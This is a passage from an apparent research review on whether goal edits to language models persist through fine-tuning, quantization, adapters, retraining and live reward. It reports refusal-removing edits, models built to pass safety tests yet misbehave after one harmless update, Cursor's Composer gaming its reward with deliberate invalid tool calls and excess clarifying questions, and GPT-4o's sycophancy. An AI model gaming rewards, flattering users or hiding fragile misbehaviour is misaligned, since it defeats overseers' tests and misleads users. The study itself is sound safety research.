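In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in two-layer networks. Each network learned to recognise several logical clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". The researchers then erased one clause and fine-tuned the network on the others. When they erased it by subtracting the weight change that learning the clause produces, the network recognised the clause again within 60 epochs in 83% of runs. Between 96% and 100% of the length of the weight change during fine-tuning lay along the line of the erasure, and they concluded that training was restoring the old encoding.

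The erasure method strongly affected recovery. After gradient ascent, which trains a network to do worse on the chosen clause, 46% of runs recovered the clause when fine-tuned on unrelated data. When the researchers instead trained a fresh network to imitate the old one on everything except the clause, no runs recovered it, even when the fine-tuning data included that clause along with all the others.

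Recovery may have followed the line of the erasure because a network this small has few other ways to produce the same output. The weights for clauses that nobody had erased also moved almost entirely along that line, which fits this explanation. Another possible reason is that training had produced the erasure, so later gradients could easily act on the same weights. Glass and colleagues computed their edit from a formula, in networks with billions of weights, so their result may not extend to edits made by training.

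### Whether models spring back towards pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* gives a more general reason to expect old behaviour to return. Its theory treats training as compression, since a model that predicts a dataset well can encode it in fewer bits. If a model has been fitted to a large pretraining set and an alignment set k times smaller, the theory predicts that a small amount of new data will worsen its compression of the alignment set about k times as fast as its compression of the pretraining set. The paper compares this to two springs in series, where the weaker one stretches further. But the derivation assumes the model is fitted to all the data together, while developers train on the datasets one after another.

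The researchers tested for this rebound by training Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training started out better but deteriorated faster, and the decline later levelled off. The effect was stronger in larger models, though the largest tested had 7 billion parameters. The second round trained the opposite behaviour directly, so a pull towards pretraining is hard to separate from ordinary learning.

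Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that the rebound works in both directions. Models they had first trained to be safe quickly lost their safety when trained on unsafe answers, and models first trained to misbehave quickly returned to normal when trained on harmless answers. If this extends to internal edits, harmful changes would be as easy to lose as beneficial ones.

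Huang and colleagues also ran a version whose second round used general instruction data not specifically related to safety. Safety still declined, and faster in models that had learned to refuse with one fixed sentence than in models trained on varied refusals. This is better evidence for a rebound, because the new data did not directly train the models to give unsafe answers.

As with embedded steering, models that returned to their old behaviour still kept some effect of the earlier training. The researchers took models whose safety had fallen back to its starting level and measured the probability these models assigned to the original safety examples. In one set of runs with Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 before any safety training. It was −1.041 in a model that had received 1,024 steps of safety training and then returned to its starting level of safety,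 so each token was about 40% more probable on average. Models with longer initial training also relearned safe behaviour faster. The theory behind these experiments covers fine-tuning on limited data, and Huang and colleagues don't extend it to direct edits of a model's internal representations.

In the main result of Glass and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning restored refusal in the edited models and left it almost unchanged in the unedited ones. A pull towards pretraining does not explain this. Models learn to refuse mostly after pretraining, so the pull should have made them refuse less. The refusals in the training data are a simpler explanation, especially since ten safety examples were enough to restore refusal in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

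The two explanations lead to different predictions when later training data is unrelated to the edited goal. A goal that came from pretraining could still return if models spring back, but the edit should keep working if the content of the data decides the outcome. The brevity edit comes closest to this case because little in the data opposed it. It kept its full effect in all three Llama models but lost it completely in SOLAR after training on the same data, so the content of the data cannot be the whole explanation either.

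## What frozen weights guarantee and what they leave open

When a developer freezes an edited model, every later request runs on the same numbers. If θ₀ stands for the weights before the edit and e for the edit, the weights after t requests are

θₜ = θ₀ + e, for every t

The edit may make a frozen model fail often at its work, but those failures can't create training pressure against the edit because nobody uses them to update the weights. The second premise of the erosion argument is therefore false for a frozen model.

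If a model's weights θ don't change, the probability p(y | x; θ) that it gives each possible output y for an input x also stays the same, apart from tiny numerical differences between computers. The answers can still vary, because the software usually picks each token at random according to those probabilities. This guarantee fully covers embedded steering. Activation steering also needs software that changes the activations at run time, and an engineer could switch that off without changing the weights.

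Freezing doesn't make an edit work on every input. In the experiments of Glass and colleagues, Qwen3-14B still refused 12% of harmful prompts right after an edit meant to remove refusal, and freezing the model at that point would have preserved that rate. Even an edit that fails on only one request in 10,000 will fail about 100 times a day in a service that handles a million requests a day. The failure rate can rise if users start asking for different things, and anyone who finds a prompt that defeats the edit can reuse it for as long as the model is in service.

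Behaviour can also change over a long conversation. The input x includes everything said so far, so it changes with each message, and the added context might overcome an edit that worked at the start. A company can also stop serving a version whose weights are frozen. On 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT conversations that had used GPT-5.1 continued automatically on newer models.

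### Compression after an edit

Developers often compress a model by storing its weights at lower numerical precision, which is called quantization. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) describes compression to 4 bits per weight as the standard final step before release. It involves no training, but it changes almost every weight. The simplest method rounds each weight w in a group to the nearest multiple of a step Δ, which depends on the largest weight in the group and the number of bits N:

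Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹, and Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ)

If the largest weight is 200, the rounding step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose an edit raises one weight from 3 to 5. At 4 bits, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 3.1 and 4.7, so most of the change survives.

The best-known evidence that compression can undo an edit comes from unlearning. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made models unlearn either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then compressed the models. With unlearning methods that also tried to protect other knowledge, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before compression and 83% after 4-bit compression. In one case, an unlearned model scored 13% as high as the original at reproducing the novels' text. After both were compressed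 to 4 bits, it scored 89% as high. Compression to 8 bits made little difference, and two more elaborate 4-bit methods were no better than simple rounding at preserving the unlearning.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. Unlearning typically uses a learning rate of 0.00001 or less to avoid damaging the model, whereas the rate in Llama-3-8B's main training peaked at 0.0003. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that after standard unlearning methods, more than 99.9% of weights round to the same 4-bit value as they would have without unlearning.

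That can't be the whole explanation, because an edit that pushes a weight across a rounding boundary moves it by a full step. Suppose 1,000 weights are evenly spread between boundaries and an edit raises each by 0.1% of a step. About one of them will jump a whole step, so the total change is the same as before rounding. An edit can therefore survive on average even when rounding leaves 99.9% of the weights unchanged, although rounding adds a lot of noise. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) attributes the failure to this noise. It finds that forgetting depends on a few sharp directions in the loss, where small disturbances have large effects.

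Embedded steering may be less affected by the noise. After the edit, each column of W′ has no component along d. Rounding errors average about 0.29Δ per entry and would put back a random component of about that size. If Δ is half the size of a typical weight, this is roughly 15% of what the edit removed, assuming d was no more prominent in the matrix than any other direction. This is a rough estimate, and none of the experiments here compressed a model with embedded steering.

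A later test found no recovery. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, put the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B through 100 unlearning requests by gradient ascent. Its accuracy on the targeted material fell from 78.9% to zero and stayed there after 4-bit compression. But the unlearning had ruined the model. In a similar run at a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell from 65.5% to 6.2%. Zhang and colleagues had found the same exception, in which unlearning by gradient ascent with no protection for other knowledge survived compression but left the model useless. The two papers are therefore compatible, and both suggest that large, destructive changes survive compression better than careful ones.

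Newer methods withstand compression better without destroying the model. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits, though 4-bit compression did some damage to general performance. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), compression raised a score for reproducing forgotten news text by 4.7 points, to 5.8, still well below the 20.1 of a compressed model that had never trained on the articles. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, knowledge returned with every gradient-based method, but the recovery gaps were only 0.06 to 0.07. However, making unlearning more robust can also remove related knowledge that the model should keep. Zhang and colleagues tried higher learning rates on the parts of the network most relevant to the forgotten text. In one compressed model, this cut the score for reproducing the novels from 66 to zero, but it also lowered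 the score for related knowledge from 53 to 43.

Compression is easier to guard against than continued training because it usually happens once, before release. A developer can test the edit on the compressed model. If the edit still works, the guarantee for frozen weights applies to that version from then on.

### Customer fine-tuning and adapters

Some developers let customers fine-tune a released model. This brings back the gradient steps that freezing had ruled out, though only in the customer's own version. The customer often trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaves the original ones alone. In a common design called LoRA, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to a matrix of the model. If that matrix carries the steering edit W′, then dᵀW′ = 0 and

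dᵀ(W′ + BA) = dᵀBA

The combined matrix can write along d again whenever dᵀBA isn't zero. A developer who compared the base weights with the released file would find them identical, even if the customer's version had regained the old behaviour.

Customers can undo an edit without intending to. Guo and colleagues undid much of a model's refusal training with 100 harmless examples. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned Yi-6B, whose forgetting had survived compression, on data unrelated to the forgotten material. Accuracy on that material rose from zero to 6.5% with 30% as many examples as the forgotten set contained, to 38.8% with 60% as many, and to 65.7% with an equal number. An edit that survives compression can evidently still fail after ordinary fine-tuning.

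OpenAI is closing this route. According to its *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on its self-serve platform lost the option in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft, by contrast, said on its Foundry blog that current customers could go on training gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini, and that hundreds of customers had used fine-tuned versions (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

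The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, because anyone can download the weights and train them further. Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* cites a case in which training on a small collection of web text turned OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b back into something like a model that had only been pretrained.

### Which deployed models have frozen weights

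Anthropic makes the clearest commitment. Its *Model IDs and versioning*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, states that each model ID refers to one fixed version whose weights and configuration the company does not update. An improved version gets a new ID. The commitment doesn't cover the software around the model, and Anthropic warns that changes to the request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic can occasionally alter behaviour slightly while the weights stay the same.

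OpenAI offers programmers dated snapshots of its models, but a model's name in ChatGPT is a less reliable guide to what is running. In May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant under the same name, making its answers easier to read and less crowded with bullet points. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement whether the weights had changed. Other updates clearly didn't involve the weights. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. The following month, it restored the thinking time it had accidentally reduced in one of GPT-5.2 Thinking's settings. A user who noticed any of these changes might have concluded that the model had been learning.

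Personalisation can give the same impression. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* describes how ChatGPT remembers details about its users and how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, takes notes on their preferences. The model receives such notes as part of its input, as it does documents retrieved from a database, so its weights don't change.

Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's pattern of separate releases suggest this was still broadly true in late 2026, at least for the best-known chat models. Nobody seems to have counted how many deployed models of all kinds are frozen.

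The main exception is in coding. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its Composer model on users' responses. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result and releases it, as often as every five hours. Each version is frozen while people use it, but after an edit, Composer could be trained again several times a day.

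### Why safety testing relies on fixed weights

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that safety testing depends on freezing the model, a step that is easily overlooked. Developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it, so the model people use is the one that was evaluated. If the model kept learning from its users, the results would describe a model that no longer existed. The essay imagines a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, so over thousands of conversations the assistant refuses less and less, even though no one has attacked it.

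Chan adds that current safety evaluations cost too much to repeat continually. Cursor runs tests before each release of Composer, but it describes them as checks that the new version hasn't become significantly worse, which is narrower than checking whether the model is safe.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that researchers could instead monitor a changing model's internal mechanisms, for instance by checking after every update that the features behind refusal are still there. Glass and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because refusal largely returned in some of their models even though the edit stayed in the weights. Comparing two files is enough to show that a frozen model still has the weights evaluators tested.

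This stability may not last long, because companies often replace their models. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT in March 2026 and a new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. Snapshots for programmers last longer. The GPT-5 snapshot of August 2025 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal concerns require it to act faster.

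A test result may apply to a product only briefly, but that doesn't make it wrong while the tested version is in use. Developers know when they will replace a version, so evaluators can test the new one before release. If a goal was edited in the old version, that test needs to check for the edit, because a retrained successor may not have inherited it.

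## Periodic retraining and small, frequent updates

Whether a new version inherits an edit depends first on the weights its training starts from. Let θ₀ be the weights before the edit, e the edit, and u the changes made by the new round of training. A developer has three options:

- Start from the edited weights. The new version has weights θ₀ + e + u, and training may erode the edit.
- Start from an unedited checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved earlier. If that copy is θ₀, the new version has weights θ₀ + u, and e is missing from the outset.
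- Train from scratch. The weights start as random numbers, and neither θ₀ nor e plays any part.

The erosion argument applies only when training starts from the edited weights. If the developer retrains from an unedited checkpoint or from scratch, the new model lacks the edit, and the developer has to make it again. Someone who saw the old behaviour in that model might wrongly conclude that gradient descent had undone the edit.

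Cost gives developers a reason to reuse existing weights. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider full retraining too expensive for frequent updates and describe continual pre-training, which trains an existing model on new text, as more practical. But reusing weights does not always preserve an edit to the model's goals. Language models go through pre-training, fine-tuning and alignment, and a developer would probably edit a goal near the end. If the developer later returns to the pre-trained checkpoint, trains it on newer text and repeats the later stages, the edit is lost even though most of the training carried over.

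A steering direction may still work in a new version that shares a checkpoint with the old one, so it is worth trying before searching for another. If the new version was trained from scratch, the old direction is almost certainly useless, because the order of a network's internal coordinates is arbitrary. Swapping two coordinates throughout a network would leave its outputs unchanged, but a direction recorded before the swap would point the wrong way.

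Behaviour can also pass between versions through training data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models on their own filtered outputs. A successor might imitate the edited behaviour if it is trained on the edited model's answers, or the original behaviour if it is trained on answers from an unedited predecessor.

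### Making and testing the edit again

The procedure Glass and colleagues used shows the work involved. For refusal in the Llama models, they computed one candidate direction per layer. They rejected candidates that came from the last fifth of the layers, failed to cause refusal when added, or changed the model's behaviour on harmless prompts too much. From the rest, they kept the direction whose removal reduced refusal most. For the other edits, they used a search program to run 200 trials with different directions and strengths, aiming for a large effect on the target behaviour and little change on 100 harmless prompts.

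This takes little computation compared with training a model. For a real goal, it would be harder to write prompts that separate a model pursuing the goal from one that isn't, and to decide what counts as success. Developers could reuse the prompts for later versions, though a more capable model might pursue the goal in situations the prompts don't cover. Where the software allows changes at run time, Glass and colleagues prefer activation steering to embedded steering, because developers can recompute the vector after each round of training.

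Small changes between versions are hard to detect. Qwen3-14B's 12% refusal rate after its edit was measured on only 100 prompts, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 6% to 19%. If the rate rose by half a percentage point with each update, a test of this size would miss the change every time, yet after 40 updates the rate would be 20 points higher. At Cursor's fastest pace of one release every five hours, 40 updates would take a little over eight days. Developers therefore need to compare each version with the first edited one as well as with its immediate predecessor.

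Averages can also hide a change. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares eight releases from four model families. Between the two rounds of testing, the success rate of harmful prompts rose by 8% overall for GPT models, but it rose by 18% for multimodal prompts and fell by 4% for text-only prompts. The overall rate rose by 10% for Claude models and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of retraining, but they show that a new version can be less safe than the old one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a change that a single overall score would have missed because it affected only some of the tendencies tested. A test for an edit should therefore report the edited behaviour separately.

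### Whether a low learning rate makes erosion negligible

Online updating always starts from the edited weights, but one reply to the erosion argument is that live updates use such a low learning rate that the erosion hardly matters. The table below converts the half-life under plain gradient descent, ln 2/(ηλ) steps, into time. The figures are hypothetical and assume a curvature λ of 10:

| Learning rate | Half-life in steps | At 48 steps a day | At 1,000 steps a day |
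|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 6,900 | 144 days | 7 days |
| 0.000001 | 69,000 | 3.9 years | 69 days |
| 0.0000001 | 690,000 | 39 years | 1.9 years |

A low learning rate η slows the erosion of an edit but doesn't prevent it. After n steps, about exp(−ηnλ) of the edit remains, so the total amount of training, ηn, matters more than the size of each step. A thousand steps at η = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps at η = 0.000001 both leave about 90% of the edit. In this simple model, splitting one large retraining into many small updates doesn't protect the edit if the data and the total amount of training stay the same.

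The consistency of the opposing signal matters too. Under Adam, n steps that all push a weight the same way move it by about ηn, but n steps in random directions typically move it by only about η√n. With 48 steps a day at η = 0.000001, a year of training would move the weight by 0.0175 if the push were constant and by about 0.00013 if it were random. A weak but persistent bias in the live data could undo more of an edit than a strong one that keeps changing direction.

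In Glass and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning, the learning rate rose to 0.00001 and then declined, and its sum over all steps was about 0.005. Their reinforcement learning ran for about 420 steps at 0.000001, for a sum of 0.0004. This twelvefold difference may partly explain why reinforcement learning left the refusal edit almost fully effective, although the two runs also used different data. Online updating at 0.000001, with 48 steps a day, would reach the supervised total in about 107 days. Guo and colleagues undid much of a model's refusal training with 25 steps at 0.00005, a total that the same online updating would reach in 26 days.

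### Measurements of learning rate and training length

Early measurements suggest that the learning rate matters more than the number of steps. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports on fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass through Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. The table gives the share of answers to harmful prompts that a GPT-4 judge rated highly harmful. Before fine-tuning, this share was 0.3%. The batch size is the number of examples per step.

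| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 0.00005 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 roughly doubled the harm. Reducing the batch size from 128 to 16 increased the harm by less than half, even though it required eight times as many steps. Smaller batches also make gradients noisier, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of steps.

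Longer training on the same examples did no further damage. The share was 16.1% after one pass, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five. However, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites Lyu and colleagues (2024), who found that harm generally increased with more passes, and notes that researchers had mostly not explored the learning rate or the optimiser. Repeated passes are also a poor model of online updating, because the gradient from a fixed dataset weakens as the model fits it, while live use keeps supplying new examples.

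More recent work supports low learning rates, within limits. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that better training settings cut the success rate of harmful prompts from 16% to under 5% in two small Llama models. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks and found that raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002 made all three lose much more safety on most tasks. But Mistral-7B lost a lot of safety even at the lower rate. It was already the least safe before fine-tuning, complying with 65.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 12.75% for Llama-3-8B and 9.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. The higher rate also improved accuracy on most tasks, which gives developers a reason to use it. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) instead adapts continual learning methods to limit the loss of safety.

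A low learning rate seems to help even when a model learns the new task equally well. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models at a range of learning rates. Among models with the same training loss, those trained at lower rates kept more of their general abilities, and their internal representations had changed less from the original. Most of that change happened early in training.

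Their explanation is that larger steps are less efficient. As a step gets longer, the representations drift roughly in proportion to its length, but each additional bit of length lowers the loss by less. Suppose a full step lowers the loss by 4 units and a half step lowers it by 3. Lowering it by 12 takes three full steps or four half steps, and the half steps cover only two-thirds of the distance. The total ηn doesn't capture this advantage of smaller steps. However, Rofin and colleagues measured general abilities, and neither they nor the safety studies tested an internal edit.

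### Why behaviour may change sooner

The long half-lives in the hypothetical table are for plain gradient descent. Adam can remove an edit much faster when a weak gradient pushes against it consistently. At η = 0.00001 and 48 steps a day, an edit of size 0.01 would disappear in 21 days under Adam, but its half-life under plain gradient descent with λ = 0.001 would be about 4,000 years. Frequent restarts of the optimiser also matter, because right after a restart Adam's running averages contain only the newest gradient, so its first step moves every weight by about η, even where the gradient is tiny.

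Behaviour can also return in another way, long before the edit decays. In Glass and colleagues' experiment, 1,024 training steps brought back much of the refusal. At 48 steps a day, that would take three weeks, while removing half of the edit itself would take about five years at the fastest rate they measured. At a tenth of the learning rate, refusal might take ten times as long to return, but they did not test this.

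An edit that barely changes at first can also erode quickly later. In the theory of Springer and colleagues, harm early in training grows with the fourth power of the total amount of training. If the first month of updates raised the rate of unsafe answers by 0.1 points, the first four months would raise it by about 26 points. The half-life formula instead predicts the fastest loss at the start. Developers don't know which pattern a given edit will follow, so a month without visible change is weak evidence about the next month.

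### Models that one update can transform

The argument from low learning rates also depends on a small update having a small effect on behaviour. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) built models for which this is false. The models pass standard tests but misbehave after a single update on harmless data.

Bakman and colleagues define a set of forbidden question-and-answer pairs and call a model aligned if it never gives a forbidden answer. They call it robust to some update data if it stays aligned after one gradient step on those data, whatever the step size. They prove that, under mild conditions, an aligned model need not be robust. They also prove that no test based only on a model's answers can certify that it is robust, even with unlimited questions.

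The proof relies on the fact that different weights can produce identical outputs but respond differently to training. Given two successive linear layers W₁ and W₂, one can insert any invertible matrix A and its inverse between them:

W₂W₁ = (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁)

An edit to a model's weights can change its gradients without changing its outputs. Suppose a model outputs abx, where x is the input and a and b are weights. One model has a = 1 and b = 1, another has a = 0.01 and b = 100, and both return x for every input. Each is then trained for one step on the input 1 with a target of 1.1, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01. The first model's output for that input rises from 1 to 1.002, and the second's rises from 1 to 11.

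In the full proof, Bakman and colleagues choose A so that the step produces a particular forbidden answer. This works only if the model makes some error on the update data, since otherwise there is no gradient, and if those data overlap with the forbidden question in the model's internal representation. A second theorem shows that if the hidden layer has width h, a single step can produce up to h − 1 forbidden answers, so larger networks can hide more.

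The theorems don't provide a practical way to build such a language model, so the researchers trained some with a loss that has two parts:

L(θ; good answers) + L(θ − η∇L(θ; harmless data); bad answers)

The first part rewards good answers from the current weights. The second rewards bad answers from the weights the model would have after one step on 32 Alpaca examples. Bakman and colleagues applied this method to Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, separately for safety, honesty and privacy. For privacy, the bad answers were facts about fictitious authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten. The table shows Llama's scores before and after one step at η = 0.0001:

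| Test | Ordinary model | Model built to be fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful instructions (AdvBench) | 0.975 → 0.973 | 0.954 → 0.085 |
| Safe answers to harmful questions (HarmfulQA) | 0.966 → 0.965 | 0.947 → 0.427 |
| Correct answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.588 → 0.582 | 0.549 → 0.062 |
| Recall of forgotten facts | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

Mistral's AdvBench score fell similarly, from 0.948 to 0.044. A step on Alpaca examples other than the original 32 also cut the fragile Llama model's score, to 0.094, and a step on Dolly, a different instruction dataset, cut it to 0.223. Further harmless training on the original examples repaired only part of the damage, and the score was still 0.185 after 200 steps.

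The construction failed at a smaller step size, η = 0.00001. The Llama model that the researchers tried to make fragile at that rate scored only 0.54 on AdvBench before the update and 0.53 afterwards, so it failed the test from the start and the update barely changed its score. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who use very low learning rates. But these were plain gradient steps, and the same learning rate can move the weights by a very different amount under Adam.

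These results prove only that such models can exist. Bakman and colleagues deliberately trained theirs to be fragile, and they leave open whether extreme fragility ever arises in normal training. They think milder forms might, such as misalignment after several harmless updates. The ordinary Llama and Mistral models barely changed after the same step. A goal edit computed from a formula isn't designed to fail after an update, and these results don't imply that it would.

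Testing an edited model before an update measures its current behaviour and may reveal nothing about how its weights will respond to training. A developer can get better evidence by applying the planned update to a copy and testing the copy before release. The result of that test still depends on the training data. One training step on school maths problems left the fragile Llama model's AdvBench score at 0.923, so a trial update on maths would have missed a failure that training on ordinary instructions triggers at once.

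## Whether user feedback opposes or reinforces an edit

A developer who trains a model on its live use must turn users' actions into a reward. Common signals are user approval (such as a thumbs-up), task success (such as code that passes its tests) and whether the user keeps the work. None of these measures an edited goal directly, but training on them still reinforces the edit if the edited behaviour earns more reward than the behaviour it replaced, and opposes the edit if it earns less.

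Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula for the direction of the push. Let s score how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. As long as the scoring rule stays the same, the trait's average level T changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This is the covariance of ω and s over the answers the model gave before the step. Biologists use the same formula, a form of the Price equation, for traits under natural selection. It suggests a way to sort live signals:

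- A signal opposes an edit if answers that show the edited behaviour earn less, on average, than the model's other answers to the same prompts.
- A signal is indifferent to the edit if both kinds of answer earn the same.
- A signal reinforces the edit if answers that show the edited behaviour earn more.

Suppose an honesty edit leaves a model candid in 90% of its answers and flattering in the other 10%. Users prefer flattery, so a training step multiplies the probability of candid answers by 0.998 and of flattering ones by 1.018. The covariance between candour and this multiplier is −0.0018, so the candid share falls to 89.82%. The covariance formula measures the push on behaviour, whereas the dot-product test measures the push on an edit's weights.

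Training can change a trait that the reward doesn't measure. Soubki and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers, and added a user's suggested answer to each question. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When they were right 25% of the time or less, wrong suggestions had almost no effect. The reward rule was the same throughout, so whether rewarding success makes a model more deferential can depend on the training tasks.

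The same happened with internal features of a two-billion-parameter model during training on maths problems. Features that were initially more active in successful answers generally became more active, and features linked to failure became less active, mostly within five steps. Neither experiment started from an edited model.

### Three edits against three signals

The table gives the expected effects of user feedback on three possible edits. Reward-seeking here means basing behaviour on what the model believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's answers.

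| Edit | User approval | Task success | Whether the user keeps the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| More honesty | Opposes it where the truth disappoints, reinforces it where users notice falsehoods | Indifferent, unless deception helps to pass | Reinforces it if hidden faults come to light, opposes it if admitting a flaw leads users to discard the work |
| More brevity | Depends on what users like | Indifferent, unless the task needs reasoning written out at length | Reinforces it if unwanted output counts against the model |
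| Less reward-seeking | Opposes it where pleasing users differs from helping them | Opposes it where the tests have loopholes | Opposes it where the reward misjudges what users want |

Most of these effects vary from one request to the next, and training responds to their average. Suppose candour lowers approval by 0.2 points on 5% of requests and raises it by 0.01 points on the rest. The average change is −0.0005 points, so training on approval slightly opposes an honesty edit even though candour raises approval on 95% of requests.

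The timing of feedback also affects whether it reinforces an edit for honesty. A user can give a thumbs-up before trying the advice, whereas a record of what people keep can reflect faults they discover later, if the developer waits long enough. Any feedback signal could undo an edit against reward-seeking, because any gap between the reward and the developer's intention favours a model that looks for such gaps. Where the reward matches the intention, the signal neither opposes nor reinforces the edit.

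### What Cursor's live training rewarded

Cursor's experience shows how a small detail of a reward can change what a model learns. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with a key press. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

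0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore maximizes its reward by making no suggestion whenever p is below 25%. The real reward was more complicated, but the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This reward would probably have reinforced an edit that made Tab suggest less often.

Composer, Cursor's coding model, also learns from its users but does longer tasks, reading files and running commands as well as writing code. Jackson and colleagues release a new version as often as every five hours, so they can train each version entirely, or almost entirely, on data it produced itself. They compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, giving different versions to different users. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

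Composer also learned two strategies that Cursor had not intended. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by not writing code. Cursor wanted it to ask questions when a request was ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalize asking too many. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

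In both cases, Composer avoided a penalty by producing nothing that Cursor would score. Cursor deliberately gave Tab much the same incentive by rewarding it for showing nothing.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users have work to finish and notice when it goes wrong. The researchers reason that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. However, the reward failed to capture what users wanted twice, and Cursor had to repair it each time. The researchers say their own monitoring found the problem with clarifying questions. Real users provide better evidence than a simulation, but a developer still has to decide how the reward should count that evidence.

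Cursor did not report testing an internal edit, so its results apply to edits only by analogy. The reward might have reinforced an edit that made Composer more cautious before the repair, but opposed that edit afterwards. A developer who changes a live reward should therefore check again whether it opposes the edit. Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organisations, and training could reinforce an edit in one version but oppose the same edit in another.

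### Approval ratings and the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that led GPT-4o to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It began a full rollback on 28 April. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had said it focused too much on short-term feedback.

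This is fairly good evidence that approval ratings can oppose honesty, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update was a round of retraining rather than continuous learning from live use.

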